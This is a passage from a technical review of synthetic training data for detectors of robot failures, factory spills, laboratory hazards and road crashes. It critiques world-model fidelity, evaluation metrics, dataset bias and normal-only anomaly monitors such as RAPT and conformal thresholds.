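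To measure it, they took successful movements and altered them in six ways: too little grip force, early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and overshooting the object. They tested 12 versions of world models and had VLMs judge the videos, after checking their judgments against human annotations. The table lists some of the results. In the last column, 100% would mean the model preserved every failure.

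| World model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| Same model after training on GR-1 robot data | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| Same model after training on GR-1 robot data | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion parameters | 54% | 15.4% |
| Wan2.1, controlled by text | 58% | 87.2% |

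The 12 versions preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of the failures. The six that received numerical robot movements, as *FailureGen*'s and Dream2Fix's models do, preserved fewer than half. The text-controlled models mostly did better, but their task was easier because their instructions described the failure.

Further training on the GR-1 humanoid data, which consisted mainly of successes, made DreamDojo far better at ordinary tasks but halved the smaller version's preservation score. *FailureGen* mixes successes and failures in its adaptation data, which is a sensible precaution against such a drop, although Santhosh and colleagues did not compare the mixture with successes alone.

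The remaining share in each row includes more than the failures that the model turned into successes. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so it is unlikely to have shown a finished task in 87% of the altered ones. The judges may have counted a video as optimistic whenever it stayed close to the prediction for the correct movement, even if that prediction was poor. The scores are also consistent with only about 39 test cases per model, so small differences between models mean little.

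*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for false grasps more directly. The researchers built scenes in which a simulator confirmed that the robot never makes effective contact with an object, then tracked whether the object moved in the generated video. In the hardest scenes, the arm appeared to make contact, but the researchers had removed the control needed for contact. The object stayed still, as it should, in only 38.6% of these cases on average across six models. The figure was 23.0% for Cosmos3-Nano, the base model of *FailureGen*, and 56.1% for Ctrl-World, which Dream2Fix uses and which did best of the six.

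Cosmos3-Nano failed this test about three times in four. A few of those failures may have been videos in which the arm barely moved, which Co and colleagues also counted as failures. The models did better when the object was only near the arm's path (54.5%) or was an extra object elsewhere in the scene (75.0%). They therefore fail most often when the picture suggests a grasp and only the motion data rule it out, as in many missed grasps.

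When the simulated robot did drop an object, a VLM recognised a drop in only 24% of the videos generated by Cosmos3-Nano and 36% of those generated by Ctrl-World. All of these tests used simulators and models trained on the simulators' standard data, so a model adapted to real failures may do better.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind AHA) recorded 335 real robot episodes for *WorldOracle*. They gave seven world models the first image and the movements from each episode, then compared the predictions with what had happened. About 40% of the attempts in human-operated episodes failed. In one published example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated gripper picks it up. The study does not count how often this happens, but it measures arms and objects separately.

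Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos3-Nano scored 89.4 out of 100 for matching the real position of the robot's arm and 45.4 for matching that of the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models scored lower for the object than for the arm. In one example, the predicted arm closely follows the real one as it works on a set of drawers, but a drawer that closed in reality stays open in the video. Dream2Fix's checks on the arm therefore test something world models already do fairly well.

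Cosmos3-Nano scored 53 for reaching the right physical outcome over the first 30 seconds and 33 over whole episodes of about two minutes. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73 and 60. *FailureGen*'s clips last only 3.2 seconds, so errors have much less time to build up. But a short clip can still show a grasp incorrectly, because the movement that decides whether the grasp succeeds takes less than a second.

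*FailureGen*'s numbers hint at the bias. Its training set had ten episodes with a missed pickup, eleven with a slip and eight with a handover drop. If the 27 donors were separate episodes, then between 32 and 40 of the generated videos started from a missed pickup, but only 18 selected clips show one. At most 32 started from a handover drop, and 30 clips show one. World models that turn misses into grasps would produce this pattern, but so would differences in where the reel sits, because a movement that misses a reel in one place may hit it in another. In the real-robot test, the three failures that the detector failed to flag were all missed pickups, which is suggestive of the bias but doesn't rule out the other explanation.

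Running the altered movements on a real robot, as *WorldOracle* does, would distinguish between the two explanations. Without this check, a developer can't tell whether the events in the clip would really have happened.

Whether a generated clip shows the true result of the robot's movement matters more for some detectors than for others. A monitor that detects a reel in mid-air needs realistic, correctly labelled pictures of falling reels. It can learn from a clip even if a real robot making the same movement would not have dropped the reel. A monitor that predicts failures from the robot's next movement learns how movements lead to results, so it will also learn any false link in the video. The evidence in *FailureGen* concerns the first kind of monitor.

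Labelling generated images and videos by the intended outcome is dangerous. If a world model is meant to generate a missed grasp but generates a successful one, labelling the video "failure" teaches the detector to flag good grasps. Labelling by what the video shows avoids this error, but failures that the generator tends to turn into successes become rare in the training data. People seem to be better judges of such videos than VLMs. In *WorldSimProbe*, a VLM judged that 91.7% of videos made from unfamiliar movements followed the requested movement, while human annotators judged that 42.2% did.

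Co and colleagues also tested whether better world models make better training data. They trained robot policies on videos from three world models, using a single simulated task. Under familiar conditions, the policies succeeded in 78 to 86% of attempts. Under unfamiliar conditions, the success rate was 53% with data from Ctrl-World, 34% with data from BWM and 21% with data from Cosmos3-Nano. The three models ranked in the same order on how well they reproduced unfamiliar movements. Tests under familiar conditions alone would have missed this difference, and tests of detectors could miss similar differences.

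### Still images of spills

Some hazards, such as an oil spill on a factory floor, are visible in a single picture, so the generator does not need to predict motion. Real pictures of spills are scarce because spills are rare, companies keep the images private, and, as with road crashes, nobody wants to stage them.

In *SynSpill*, Baranwal, Voelker and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 images of spills in three stages. They first used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to create clean factory scenes, with 150 real factory photographs as a guide to colours, textures and layout. An experienced annotator then drew boxes where a leak would be plausible, such as beside a valve or a pipe joint. Finally, the generator repainted each boxed area as a spill and blended its edges into the floor. The box also served as the label, so nobody had to annotate the finished picture.

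The group tested detectors on 520 real images from public web collections and 100 from working factories. The score is an average precision that counts a spill as found if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Model | Public images | Factory images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fine-tuned on synthetic and web images | 0.84 | 0.71 |
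| RF-DETR, an object detector, same data | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| YOLOv11, an object detector, same data | 0.81 | 0.64 |

These are large gains on real pictures, but they cannot all be credited to the synthetic images, because the training data also included real web images of spills. In a separate experiment with a limited amount of real data, fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 0.71 on the public images and 0.49 on the factory images. If the scores are comparable, the synthetic images added 0.13 and 0.22. Baranwal and colleagues call the measure in the earlier experiment a hit rate, but the scores without fine-tuning are identical in both experiments, which suggests that the measure is the same. Their results tables don't include this comparison for the two object detectors.

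The factory score may also be too high. The group had 150 factory images for examples and testing, and it used 150 factory photographs to guide the generator. It says it kept some images out of the generation process, but if the two sets overlap, the synthetic scenes may have copied the look of the test scenes. The study also gives no false alarm rate for clean floors, which make up nearly all of a factory camera's footage. A puddle of water, a shadow or an old stain could easily trigger an alarm.

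### Still images of laboratory hazards

A laboratory hazard often depends on how objects relate to each other, as when an open bottle of solvent is beside a flame. Image generators can miss such details when they work from an ordinary caption. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each description into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their states and the relations between them.

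The images were based on 404 written scenarios from an existing laboratory safety benchmark. GPT-5 wrote a scene graph for each scenario and recorded which hazards were present rather than merely possible. An image generator then drew the scene from the graph. In a trial with 20 hazardous scenarios, people judged that 85% of the images made from graphs matched the description, compared with 35% of those made from captions.

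The LabHazVision dataset contains 1,207 generated images of 362 scenarios, 37% of them hazardous. These remained from an initial 1,970 after Gemini 3 Pro rejected images that did not match their scene graphs.

Gemini, which filtered the images, agreed with human annotators on only 63% of a sample and wrongly rejected some correct images with small details, such as a torn glove. The remaining hazards are therefore probably easier to see than those in a real laboratory. The generator's instructions also differed between the two classes, and those for the safe images specified a clean and compliant laboratory. A detector could therefore learn to judge safety by how tidy a room is.

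Chakraborty and colleagues tested seven general-purpose VLMs on LabHazVision, using only synthetic images. They report F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. Given the image alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86. Given the scene graph as text, with no image or explicit hazard notes, they scored 0.94 and 0.96. The models could evidently apply the safety rules but had trouble extracting the relevant facts from the image. Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to filter the dataset's images.

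The group then trained three small VLMs to write out a scene graph before giving a verdict and to focus on the relevant part of the image. On synthetic test images, the models' F1 scores rose from 0.34–0.42 to 0.66–0.81.

The group also tested these three models, and no others, on just 21 real photographs, 13 of which showed a hazard. Before training, each model found one of the 13. Afterwards, two found four and the best found seven, with no false alarms on the eight safe photographs. All three had lower recall on the real photographs than on the synthetic images, even though the real scenes were simpler. The best model's recall was 0.69 on the synthetic images and 0.54 on the real photographs. A larger real test set would require people to stage unsafe situations with safety staff supervising, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that institutions may refuse permission.

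## Synthetic crashes and road obstacles tested on real road footage

Researchers can't stage hazards on public roads, and staging them in a laboratory is difficult. But dashcams have recorded thousands of real crashes, so researchers can train a detector on synthetic crashes and test it on real ones. Most of these detectors are meant to anticipate crashes.

### Warning time and false alarms

An accident anticipation model gives each video frame a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at the first frame whose score exceeds a threshold. *EQ-TAA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the warning time as the time from that frame to the start of the accident, or zero if the alarm comes after the accident starts. The accident can start slightly before the impact, for example when a car begins to skid.

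Suppose a model scores a crash clip at 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.90 at four, three, two and one seconds before the crash. It also scores two clips of normal driving. The score never exceeds 0.25 in the first, where the road is quiet, but reaches 0.45 in the second, where the car ahead brakes hard.

| Threshold | Warning time | Normal clips with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 s | 0 of 2 |
| 0.50 | 2 s | 0 of 2 |
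| 0.30 | 3 s | 1 of 2 |
| 0.15 | 4 s | 2 of 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 gives one more second of warning but adds one false alarm. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second, roughly the distance it needs to stop on a dry road once the brakes are fully on.

As with robot monitors, a warning time means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Many studies instead average the warning time over all thresholds from 0 to 1, including low ones that nobody would use in a car.

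Guan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, report a mean warning time of 4.11 seconds on DAD, a collection of dashcam clips in which the accident begins 4.50 seconds in on average. The typical alarm thus came about 0.4 seconds after the clip started, which is a bad sign because there was often little danger to see that early. On MAA, a larger and more varied collection that they assembled, the same model's warning time was 1.99 seconds out of an available 3.16. They suspect that models overfit on small collections and make quick forecasts from recurring visual patterns.

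### Crashes from simulators and crash reports

DeepAccident is a dataset of 691 crashes simulated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Its developers based the scenarios on reports from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and recorded each from four vehicles and a roadside camera. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), which presents footage of ten real crashes on a German motorway, argues that DeepAccident's scenes are not realistic and that models trained on them would first have to overcome the gap between simulation and reality.

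Crash reports tie a simulator to real events, but police reports miss 30 to 40% of minor and non-injury crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper also criticises simulators for varying conditions independently. If a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility each occur in 1% of simulated runs, all three occur together in only one run in a million. On real roads some of these conditions are linked, since heavy rain both makes the surface slippery and reduces visibility.

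Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AccidentSim*, go from written reports to video in five steps:

1. A language model reads reports from a US crash survey and extracts the road layout, speed limit, vehicle models, directions of travel and speeds at impact.
2. CARLA simulates the crash and records how the vehicles move after they hit each other.
3. A second language model, fine-tuned on these recordings, predicts such movements for new crash descriptions.
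4. A planning algorithm supplies the movements before the impact by choosing lanes and paths that meet at the collision point.
5. A program draws the vehicles along these paths and places them in real street scenes, or in 3D reconstructions when the camera angle changes.

People rated the videos 3.9 on average for physical realism, while none of the five other systems scored above about 3.0. Zhang and colleagues also used the scenarios to train a driving policy, which cut its collision rate in simulated tests from 55% to 7%. The best competing scenario generator cut it to 11%. However, the group trained and tested the policy in CARLA, and also used CARLA for the "true" movements against which it checked its predictions.

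In one test that did use real data, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forecast where road users will go and measured its precision on trajectories recorded by Waymo vehicles. Precision was 0.389 after training on real trajectories, 0.143 after training on synthetic ones alone, and 0.452 after training on both. This resembles *Guardian*'s results with simulated and edited robot data. But the forecasting model works with coordinates, so the result doesn't show whether a detector would recognise a crash on camera.

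The physics in *AccidentSim* also does little for anticipation, because it improves the seconds after the impact, when a warning is useless. Before the impact, the vehicles follow paths that an algorithm chose because they meet. *Simulating the Unseen* points out that real drivers in an emergency may brake, swerve or freeze. Those reactions affect whether a dangerous moment becomes a crash.

### Turning a normal clip into a crash

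A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Fang and colleagues trained one on about 13,000 short clips of accidents and normal driving, each with a text description. They then gave it five-second dashcam clips without accidents, along with a text such as "An ego-car hits a car", where the ego-car is the one filming. The model redrew 22 frames, about 0.7 seconds, near the end of each clip.

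They also had the model redraw the same 22 frames using a harmless text prompt. Both versions contain generated frames, so a detector can't tell them apart just by recognising generated images. This is a sensible precaution, since robot failures made by a program can carry similar traces of how they were made.

However, the method can teach a detector very little about the early signs of a crash that would give a driver several seconds to react. At least the first 109 frames, or 3.6 seconds, are the same in both versions and come from a drive on which nothing happened. During training, these frames count as dangerous in one version and safe in the other, although the dangerous label carries less weight the further a frame is from the crash. The detector can still learn what the beginning of a generated crash looks like.

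Fang and colleagues trained their detector on 1,800 such pairs and tested it on DADA-2000, a collection of 2,000 real accident videos. They report average precision and AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accident clip scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scoring would give 0.50.

| Training data | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real accidents, best model | 0.744 | 0.833 |
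| Accidents generated by Fang and colleagues' model | 0.725 | 0.580 |
| Accidents generated by four other models | 0.698–0.752 | 0.421–0.532 |

The detector trained on generated accidents has almost as high an average precision as one trained on real accidents, but its AUC is only 0.58, which means it can barely tell accidents from normal driving. At a threshold of 0.5, its warning time was 3.9 seconds in test clips that last only five seconds. Given the low AUC, it probably also raised early alarms in many of the normal clips.

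Even this result may overstate the detector's performance, because the diffusion model learned from MM-AU, a collection of 11,727 accident videos that contains all of DADA-2000, and Fang and colleagues do not mention removing the test videos first. On two other collections, their detector reached average precisions of 0.95 and 0.99, but those tests contained only accident videos, so they could not measure false alarms on uneventful drives.

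Generating more clips helped up to about 3,000 samples, after which both average precision and AUC fell. Fang and colleagues explain that the generator stays close to the clip it starts from, so a larger set contains many near-duplicates. This fits the theoretical prediction that variety matters more than quantity.

### Why average precision can rise while AUC falls

Some of the same researchers then built a generator that focuses more on whatever causes the accident, described in *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Ten people with driving licences watched 9,727 accident videos while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. During training, the researchers used these gaze records and written accident causes to steer the generator towards the road users involved. The 9,727 videos exclude DADA-2000, so the generator was not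 trained on the test accidents.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of an anticipation model, one on real labelled accidents and the other on generated accidents that replaced the real ones. They tested both on DADA-2000.

| Accidents used for training | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.701 | 0.774 |
| Generated by LAMP, an older model | 0.698 | 0.504 |
| Generated by OAVD, an older model | 0.735 | 0.654 |
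| Generated by the new model | 0.758 | 0.689 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the higher average precision and the longer warning time. The warning time increased by 0.02 seconds, less than one video frame. They do not explain why the AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.689.

The two measures can move in opposite directions because average precision depends heavily on the top of the ranking, while AUC gives equal weight to every pair of an accident and a normal clip. Suppose two models each rank four crashes (C) and four normal clips (N), starting with the most suspicious:

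| Ranking | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| N C C C C N N N | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| C C N N N C N C | 0.75 | 0.56 |

In the lower ranking, two crashes are at the very top and the other two are below most of the normal driving. Training on generated accidents could have this effect if only some real crashes resemble the generated ones.

The measures may also score different things. Fang and colleagues calculate AUC over whole videos, while average precision may be based on single frames. In Li and colleagues' table, the detector trained with LAMP has a chance-level AUC but almost the same average precision as the detector trained on real accidents. Fang and colleagues report a detector with an AUC of 0.42 and an average precision of 0.698. A model can apparently reach an average precision of about 0.70 on this test without being able to tell accident videos from normal ones, which makes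 0.758 less impressive.

The gain could still be useful, because a practical alarm has to work on the highest-ranked cases, where false alarms are few. To find out, Li and colleagues would have to report how many accidents each detector catches at the same low false alarm rate.

Another weakness is that the labels come from the text given to the generator, not from what the video shows. In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked their generator to replace one kind of road user with another, such as a cyclist with a car. Only 55% of checks found the requested object in the area where people had looked. Commercial generators also had trouble producing what was requested. In one example, Kling showed the other road users moving away from the camera instead of colliding with it. Robot world models make a similar error when they turn missed grasps into successful ones.

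### Adding generated crashes to real ones

In May 2026, Guan and colleagues published a test of generated crash clips as a supplement to real ones. A VLM estimates the mix of environmental conditions in the real clips so that the generated clips have a similar mix. For each crash, a language model receives a road map and an accident type and writes paths that cross at a stated time. People discard implausible results, and a diffusion model then draws the scene frame by frame from the planned vehicle positions. The maps mainly show intersections, T-junctions and straight roads because a US survey found that over 70% of crashes happen at intersections or on straight roads.

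Guan and colleagues changed the training data for DAD in three ways. The table shows the results for their own anticipation model.

| Training data | Average precision | Mean warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Original real clips | 0.858 | 4.11 s |
| Original plus 40% generated clips | 0.901 | 3.71 s |
| Original plus 40% more real clips | 0.909 | 4.02 s |
| 40% of the real clips replaced with generated ones | 0.838 | 3.40 s |

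Adding generated clips gave most of the gain in precision that the same number of extra real clips would have given, so they could help developers who can't get more real ones. Replacing real clips with generated ones lowered both measures.

They also shortened the warning time by 0.40 seconds. Guan and colleagues argue that a larger training set prevents overfitting and makes the model wait for better evidence. That may be part of the reason, since the original warning time was suspiciously long. But adding real clips shortened it by only 0.09 seconds, so the size of the training set can't explain the whole reduction. The generated crashes may contain fewer early signs of danger.

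Six other models also gained average precision, by between 3 and 20 points, when Guan and colleagues added the generated clips, but five of them gave later warnings. DSTA had both the largest gain in average precision, from 0.561 to 0.765, and the largest drop in mean warning time, from 3.66 to 2.21 seconds. Guan and colleagues say they retrained older models for the tests on MAA, but not whether they did so for the original DAD scores. If they took those scores from earlier papers, a new training set-up could account for some of the gains. They also give no false alarm rates. Nor do they give results from repeated training runs, so the difference between 0.901 and 0.909 could be noise.

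Their examples of missed accidents suggest a limit that more training clips would not remove. In one, a truck ran over a kerb hidden by snow. In another, a car hit the filming vehicle from behind at a red light. The front camera could not see the car approaching, so the model reacted only after the jolt. In a false alarm, a car set off at a green light towards another that had not yet moved, and the model classified the safe gap between them as dangerous.

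### Models trained on real collisions and near misses

The crashes Guan and colleagues generated happen in front of the filming vehicle without involving it. Real dashcam collections also contain many crashes that the driver only witnessed. But a system that warns its own driver needs to predict specifically whether the filming vehicle is about to collide.

*BADAS* (2025) presents a collision prediction model built on V-JEPA2, a video model that learned how scenes develop by predicting hidden parts of videos. The developers fine-tuned V-JEPA2 on about 40,000 real clips from the dashcam company Nexar, filmed from the vehicle at risk. They report that the resulting model outperformed academic accident detectors and commercial collision warning systems on crashes involving the filming vehicle.

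To make that comparison, they relabelled three public collections, including DAD and DADA-2000, so that only events relevant to the filming vehicle counted. This makes sense for a driver's warning system, but it also favours a model trained for that task over older ones that learned to detect any crash in view. None of the studies of generated accidents above compared its detectors with *BADAS*, so it is unknown how much of the advantage comes from training on real collisions and how much from a stronger base model.

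*Beyond the Beep* (2026), which introduces the next version, explains that the original training set of 40,000 real clips lacked rare situations, which made performance fragile. The developers responded by collecting more data and selecting it more carefully. The original model also took 2.5 seconds to process each stretch of video. It was meant to predict only two seconds ahead, so it could not have warned a driver in time. The new version includes smaller models for use in vehicles.

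Real examples of danger are easier to collect if near misses are included. *Simulating the Unseen* cites a US study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. A near miss is still a hazard, so a warning before one is correct even though no crash follows. Near misses are harder to define, because time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction, often drops below 1.5 seconds without any consequence. A low limit excludes real hazards, while a high one trains the detector to raise an alarm in ordinary dense traffic.

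Nexar's public dataset contains 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 normal clips. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) gives the model clips from this dataset that end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, and the model has to judge whether an event is coming. This fixes the warning time in advance, so a model can't improve its score by raising its alarm at the first frame.

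### Unfamiliar obstacles

Anticipation models mostly detect dangerous behaviour by familiar road users. A mattress on the motorway is a different problem because it lies still and the detector's training data may not include one there. Pasting objects into street scenes gives exact labels without manual annotation, but a pasted object can have hard edges, the wrong lighting and no shadow. A detector that has learned to rely on those flaws will miss a real mattress on the road, so these detectors need tests on photographs of real obstacles.

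A vehicle must also act on what it detects. The *Fail2Drive* (2026) benchmark measures how driving policies cope with unfamiliar situations in the CARLA simulator. As *BLUE* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 200 short routes in 100 pairs. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario, and the other keeps the same road, traffic and goal but changes one thing. The benchmark's 17 scenario types include obstacles with a new appearance or layout, animals crossing the road and a completely blocked road.

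The score is the relative change in performance from the standard routes to the altered ones. If a policy completes 80% of the standard routes and 60% of the altered ones, the score is 100 × (60 − 80)/80 = −25%. Because the routes are paired, harder roads can't explain the drop. The sim-to-real gap remains, so a policy that stops for CARLA's animals might not stop for a real one.

Some altered routes contain only irrelevant visual changes, and the policy should keep driving normally on them. These routes matter as much as the ones with obstacles, because a policy that brakes whenever something looks new would do well on the routes with animals but badly on these. A detector trained only on normal examples can make the same mistake, such as raising an alarm over a green towel. Tests of obstacle detectors on real footage would also benefit from this design, using footage of the same stretch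 of road with a hazard, with a harmless novelty and with neither.

### What dashcam collections leave out

Dashcam datasets contain real crashes, but not a random sample of them. Liu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gathered 36,196 clips for *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* from the social platforms Bilibili and X, by searching for keywords and following channels that specialise in traffic footage. They then checked that each clip clearly showed a crash or other safety event, and removed those with severe obstruction or an unstable view.

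Each of these steps makes the collection easier to learn from but less representative of real driving. Someone had to record each event, keep the file and post it, which favours dramatic crashes over scraped bumpers. Clips in which a parked van hides a child until the last moment are more likely to fail the check for obstruction, even though a warning would be especially valuable in those situations. A detector tested on the remaining clips will probably perform better than it would on the road.

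Collections also differ in where and when people filmed. DAD shows subtropical cities without snow, according to Guan and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues note that most videos in CCD, another common test collection, show sunny days. CCD is also a poor test of whether synthetic crashes help, because every model in Guan and colleagues' comparison has an average precision between 0.987 and 0.997 on it, including one that scores only 0.481 on DAD.

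MAA combines clips from a collection of traffic anomalies with clips from two collections of general driving. If most of the crashes come from one source and most of the normal clips from the others, a detector can learn to tell them apart by the camera or the video compression. Guan and colleagues gave all clips the same resolution, frame rate and length, which removes the most obvious differences between sources but not the subtler ones.

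Crashes are also far more common in these collections than in real driving. They make up about a third of the clips in DAD and CCD and two thirds of those in MAA, while the United States had roughly one road death per 80 million vehicle-miles in 2023. The proportion of crash clips affects average precision. If MAA's test clips have the same mix as the whole collection, a random ranking would score 0.67, and the older models that Guan and colleagues tested there scored between 0.70 and 0.77. On DAD, a random ranking would score about 0.35, so scores from the two collections are not comparable.

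The 1,130 normal clips in DAD total only about an hour and a half of driving. Even if a detector raised a false alarm in just 5% of these five-second clips, at the same rate a driver would get 36 false alarms an hour, because an hour contains 720 five-second stretches.

Continuous recording avoids much of this selection. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* describes a system that recorded a German motorway with roadside sensors for 128 days. The accident analysis covered 12,290 recordings of 15 minutes each. Among 831,969 vehicles, the system flagged 3,748 standing in a driving lane, 138 standing on the shoulder and 120 breakdowns. The paper does not report how many of these alarms were correct.

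## Hardware trials of detectors that learn only normal operation

Normal-only detectors learn only from recordings of the machine working properly. They therefore avoid the gaps in dashcam collections, which lack crashes nobody filmed, and in simulators, which lack failures nobody thought of.

### The case for modelling normal operation

Engineers can't list every way a robot might fail, and they often can't create the failures they do list. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that deliberately causing failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings. Normal runs are much easier to collect, and a working robot produces more of them every day. Because these runs contain no disturbances, a detector trained on them also can't learn a disturbance's traces by mistake.

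In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) considered training on artificial anomalies, a common technique in image inspection. They found no straightforward way to do this for robots, mainly because realistic anomalies in the motion of robots and objects are hard to generate. In theory, a detector that learns only normal operation can catch a failure that a classifier trained on failures would confidently label as normal.

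### How RAPT monitors a humanoid

RAPT, the humanoid monitor that Munn and colleagues developed, was trained on synthetic data, but only of normal operation. A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid walked at a commanded speed, performed two dances and threw objects, using control policies that already performed well. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of past readings forward in time, learned the normal patterns in the simulated robot's body-sensor readings.

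At each step, the network outputs an expected value μ and an expected spread σ for every sensor dimension. For walking, it predicts the new readings from the previous readings and action. For the dances and throwing, it reconstructs the current readings from a compressed summary of the motion so far, which works well only if the motion resembles the training data. A reading x then gets the score

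(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

plus a constant. If a joint is 0.3 radians from its expected angle, the first term is 4.5 when the expected spread is 0.1 radians, but only 0.5 when it is 0.3. The same deviation therefore counts for more in a joint that normally moves very predictably. The second term penalises the network for expecting a large spread everywhere.

RAPT raises an alarm if any dimension's score exceeds its highest value in the calibration runs by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all dimensions exceeds its own limit by more than three standard deviations. An optional range check flags readings outside the values seen in normal operation. Each step takes about 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available at 50 readings a second.

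Developers can calibrate these limits in simulation or on the real robot. If they calibrate in simulation, any lasting difference between the simulator and the robot can trigger an alarm, which helps with debugging. Calibrating on real runs avoids those alarms, but a fault already present during calibration would also count as normal.

In simulation, Munn and colleagues tested RAPT on 15 kinds of disturbance, including sensor faults, changed physics and communication errors. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of normal episodes, RAPT caught an average of 72% of disturbed episodes (67% to 75%, depending on the task), compared with 38% for the best of four older methods. Scoring each dimension separately contributed most to this result, because a fault often affects only a few sensors and disappears in an average over all of them.

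### Seventy-eight runs on the real robot

The hardware test had 15 normal runs and 63 anomalous ones. Munn and colleagues produced the anomalies by pushing the robot, making it collide with things, changing its payload, causing motor failures, delaying signals, adding sensor noise and feeding the sensor readings to the policy in the wrong order. The normal runs lasted one to ten minutes, and half of the longer ones took place the day after calibration.

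| Detector | Anomalous runs flagged, of 63 | Normal runs flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |

The 89% detection rate comes from 56 detections in 63 anomalous runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 79 to 95%. The false alarm rate is much less certain, because one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 32%. To confirm the 0.5% used in simulation, the group would need about 600 normal runs with no false alarms. The rate is also per run, and runs lasted at most ten minutes, so an eight-hour shift is equivalent to at least 48 runs.

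The researchers staged these anomalies, but that matters less than it would for a detector trained on failures. RAPT had no failures in its training data, so it could not have learned how the researchers make them. Staging does affect the mix of anomalies, because the researchers chose which disturbances to include and how strong to make them. Many of the runs ended early for safety, which suggests that some disturbances were severe. Slow wear over months might be harder to detect.

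RAPT also found problems that nobody had staged. While setting up the robot, Munn and colleagues learned from RAPT's alarms that the wrist motors' control gains were too low. Engineers could easily leave a mistake like this off a list of simulated failures, because they don't know they have made it.

### Finding the cause

To help engineers diagnose an alarm, RAPT traces the score back through the recurrent network to find which sensors contributed most and when. A multimodal language model then uses these findings, the joint movements, the task and, if available, one camera image to pick a likely cause from 21 categories, such as a collision, an unexpected payload or a faulty motor.

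On 16 logs from real failures, the top-ranked diagnosis was right 12 times with the image and 10 times without it. The right answer was among the top three in all 16 cases with the image and in 14 without it. Munn and colleagues limited this test to anomalies that RAPT had already detected and that developed over time. They intend the diagnosis as a starting point for a person, and it plays no part in stopping the robot.

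### Setting the threshold from normal runs

RAPT's limits follow a rule of thumb. Conformal prediction instead sets a threshold with a provable limit on false alarms, using only normal runs. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Record n normal runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Find the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α, and take the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
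5. In later runs, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds this value.

With 50 runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

The proof assumes only that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling all 51 runs would not change the probability of what was observed. This holds, for example, when the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has probability 2/51, or 3.9%.

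This 3.9% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs an engineer might have collected, and the rate from any one set can be higher or lower. With 50 runs, there is a 28% chance that the threshold's actual rate is above 5%.

Low false alarm rates also require many runs. If the rank in step 4 is higher than n, no score has that rank, and the only threshold with a guarantee is infinite. A 5% limit requires at least 19 normal runs, a 1% limit at least 99 and a 0.5% limit at least 199. Munn and colleagues calibrated the real robot on three runs, so they could not have used this method at their 0.5% target. They give other reasons for avoiding it, including the large number of sensor dimensions and the rare spikes even in normal motion.

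The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A detector that ignores the robot and draws one random number per run would satisfy it while catching about 4% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that a guarantee on missed failures would require failure data, which their method is designed not to need.

### Monitors that read the policy's own signals

A policy's internal signals can give earlier or more specific warnings than the robot's body sensors. Xu and colleagues fitted the FAIL-Detect score to observations from successful demonstrations. In simulation, its best versions reached an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76.

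Römer and colleagues developed FIPER, which adds information about the policy's actions. It calculates two scores:

- **Novelty of the observation.** One small network has fixed random weights, and another learns to reproduce its output on successful runs. On unfamiliar observations, their outputs diverge.
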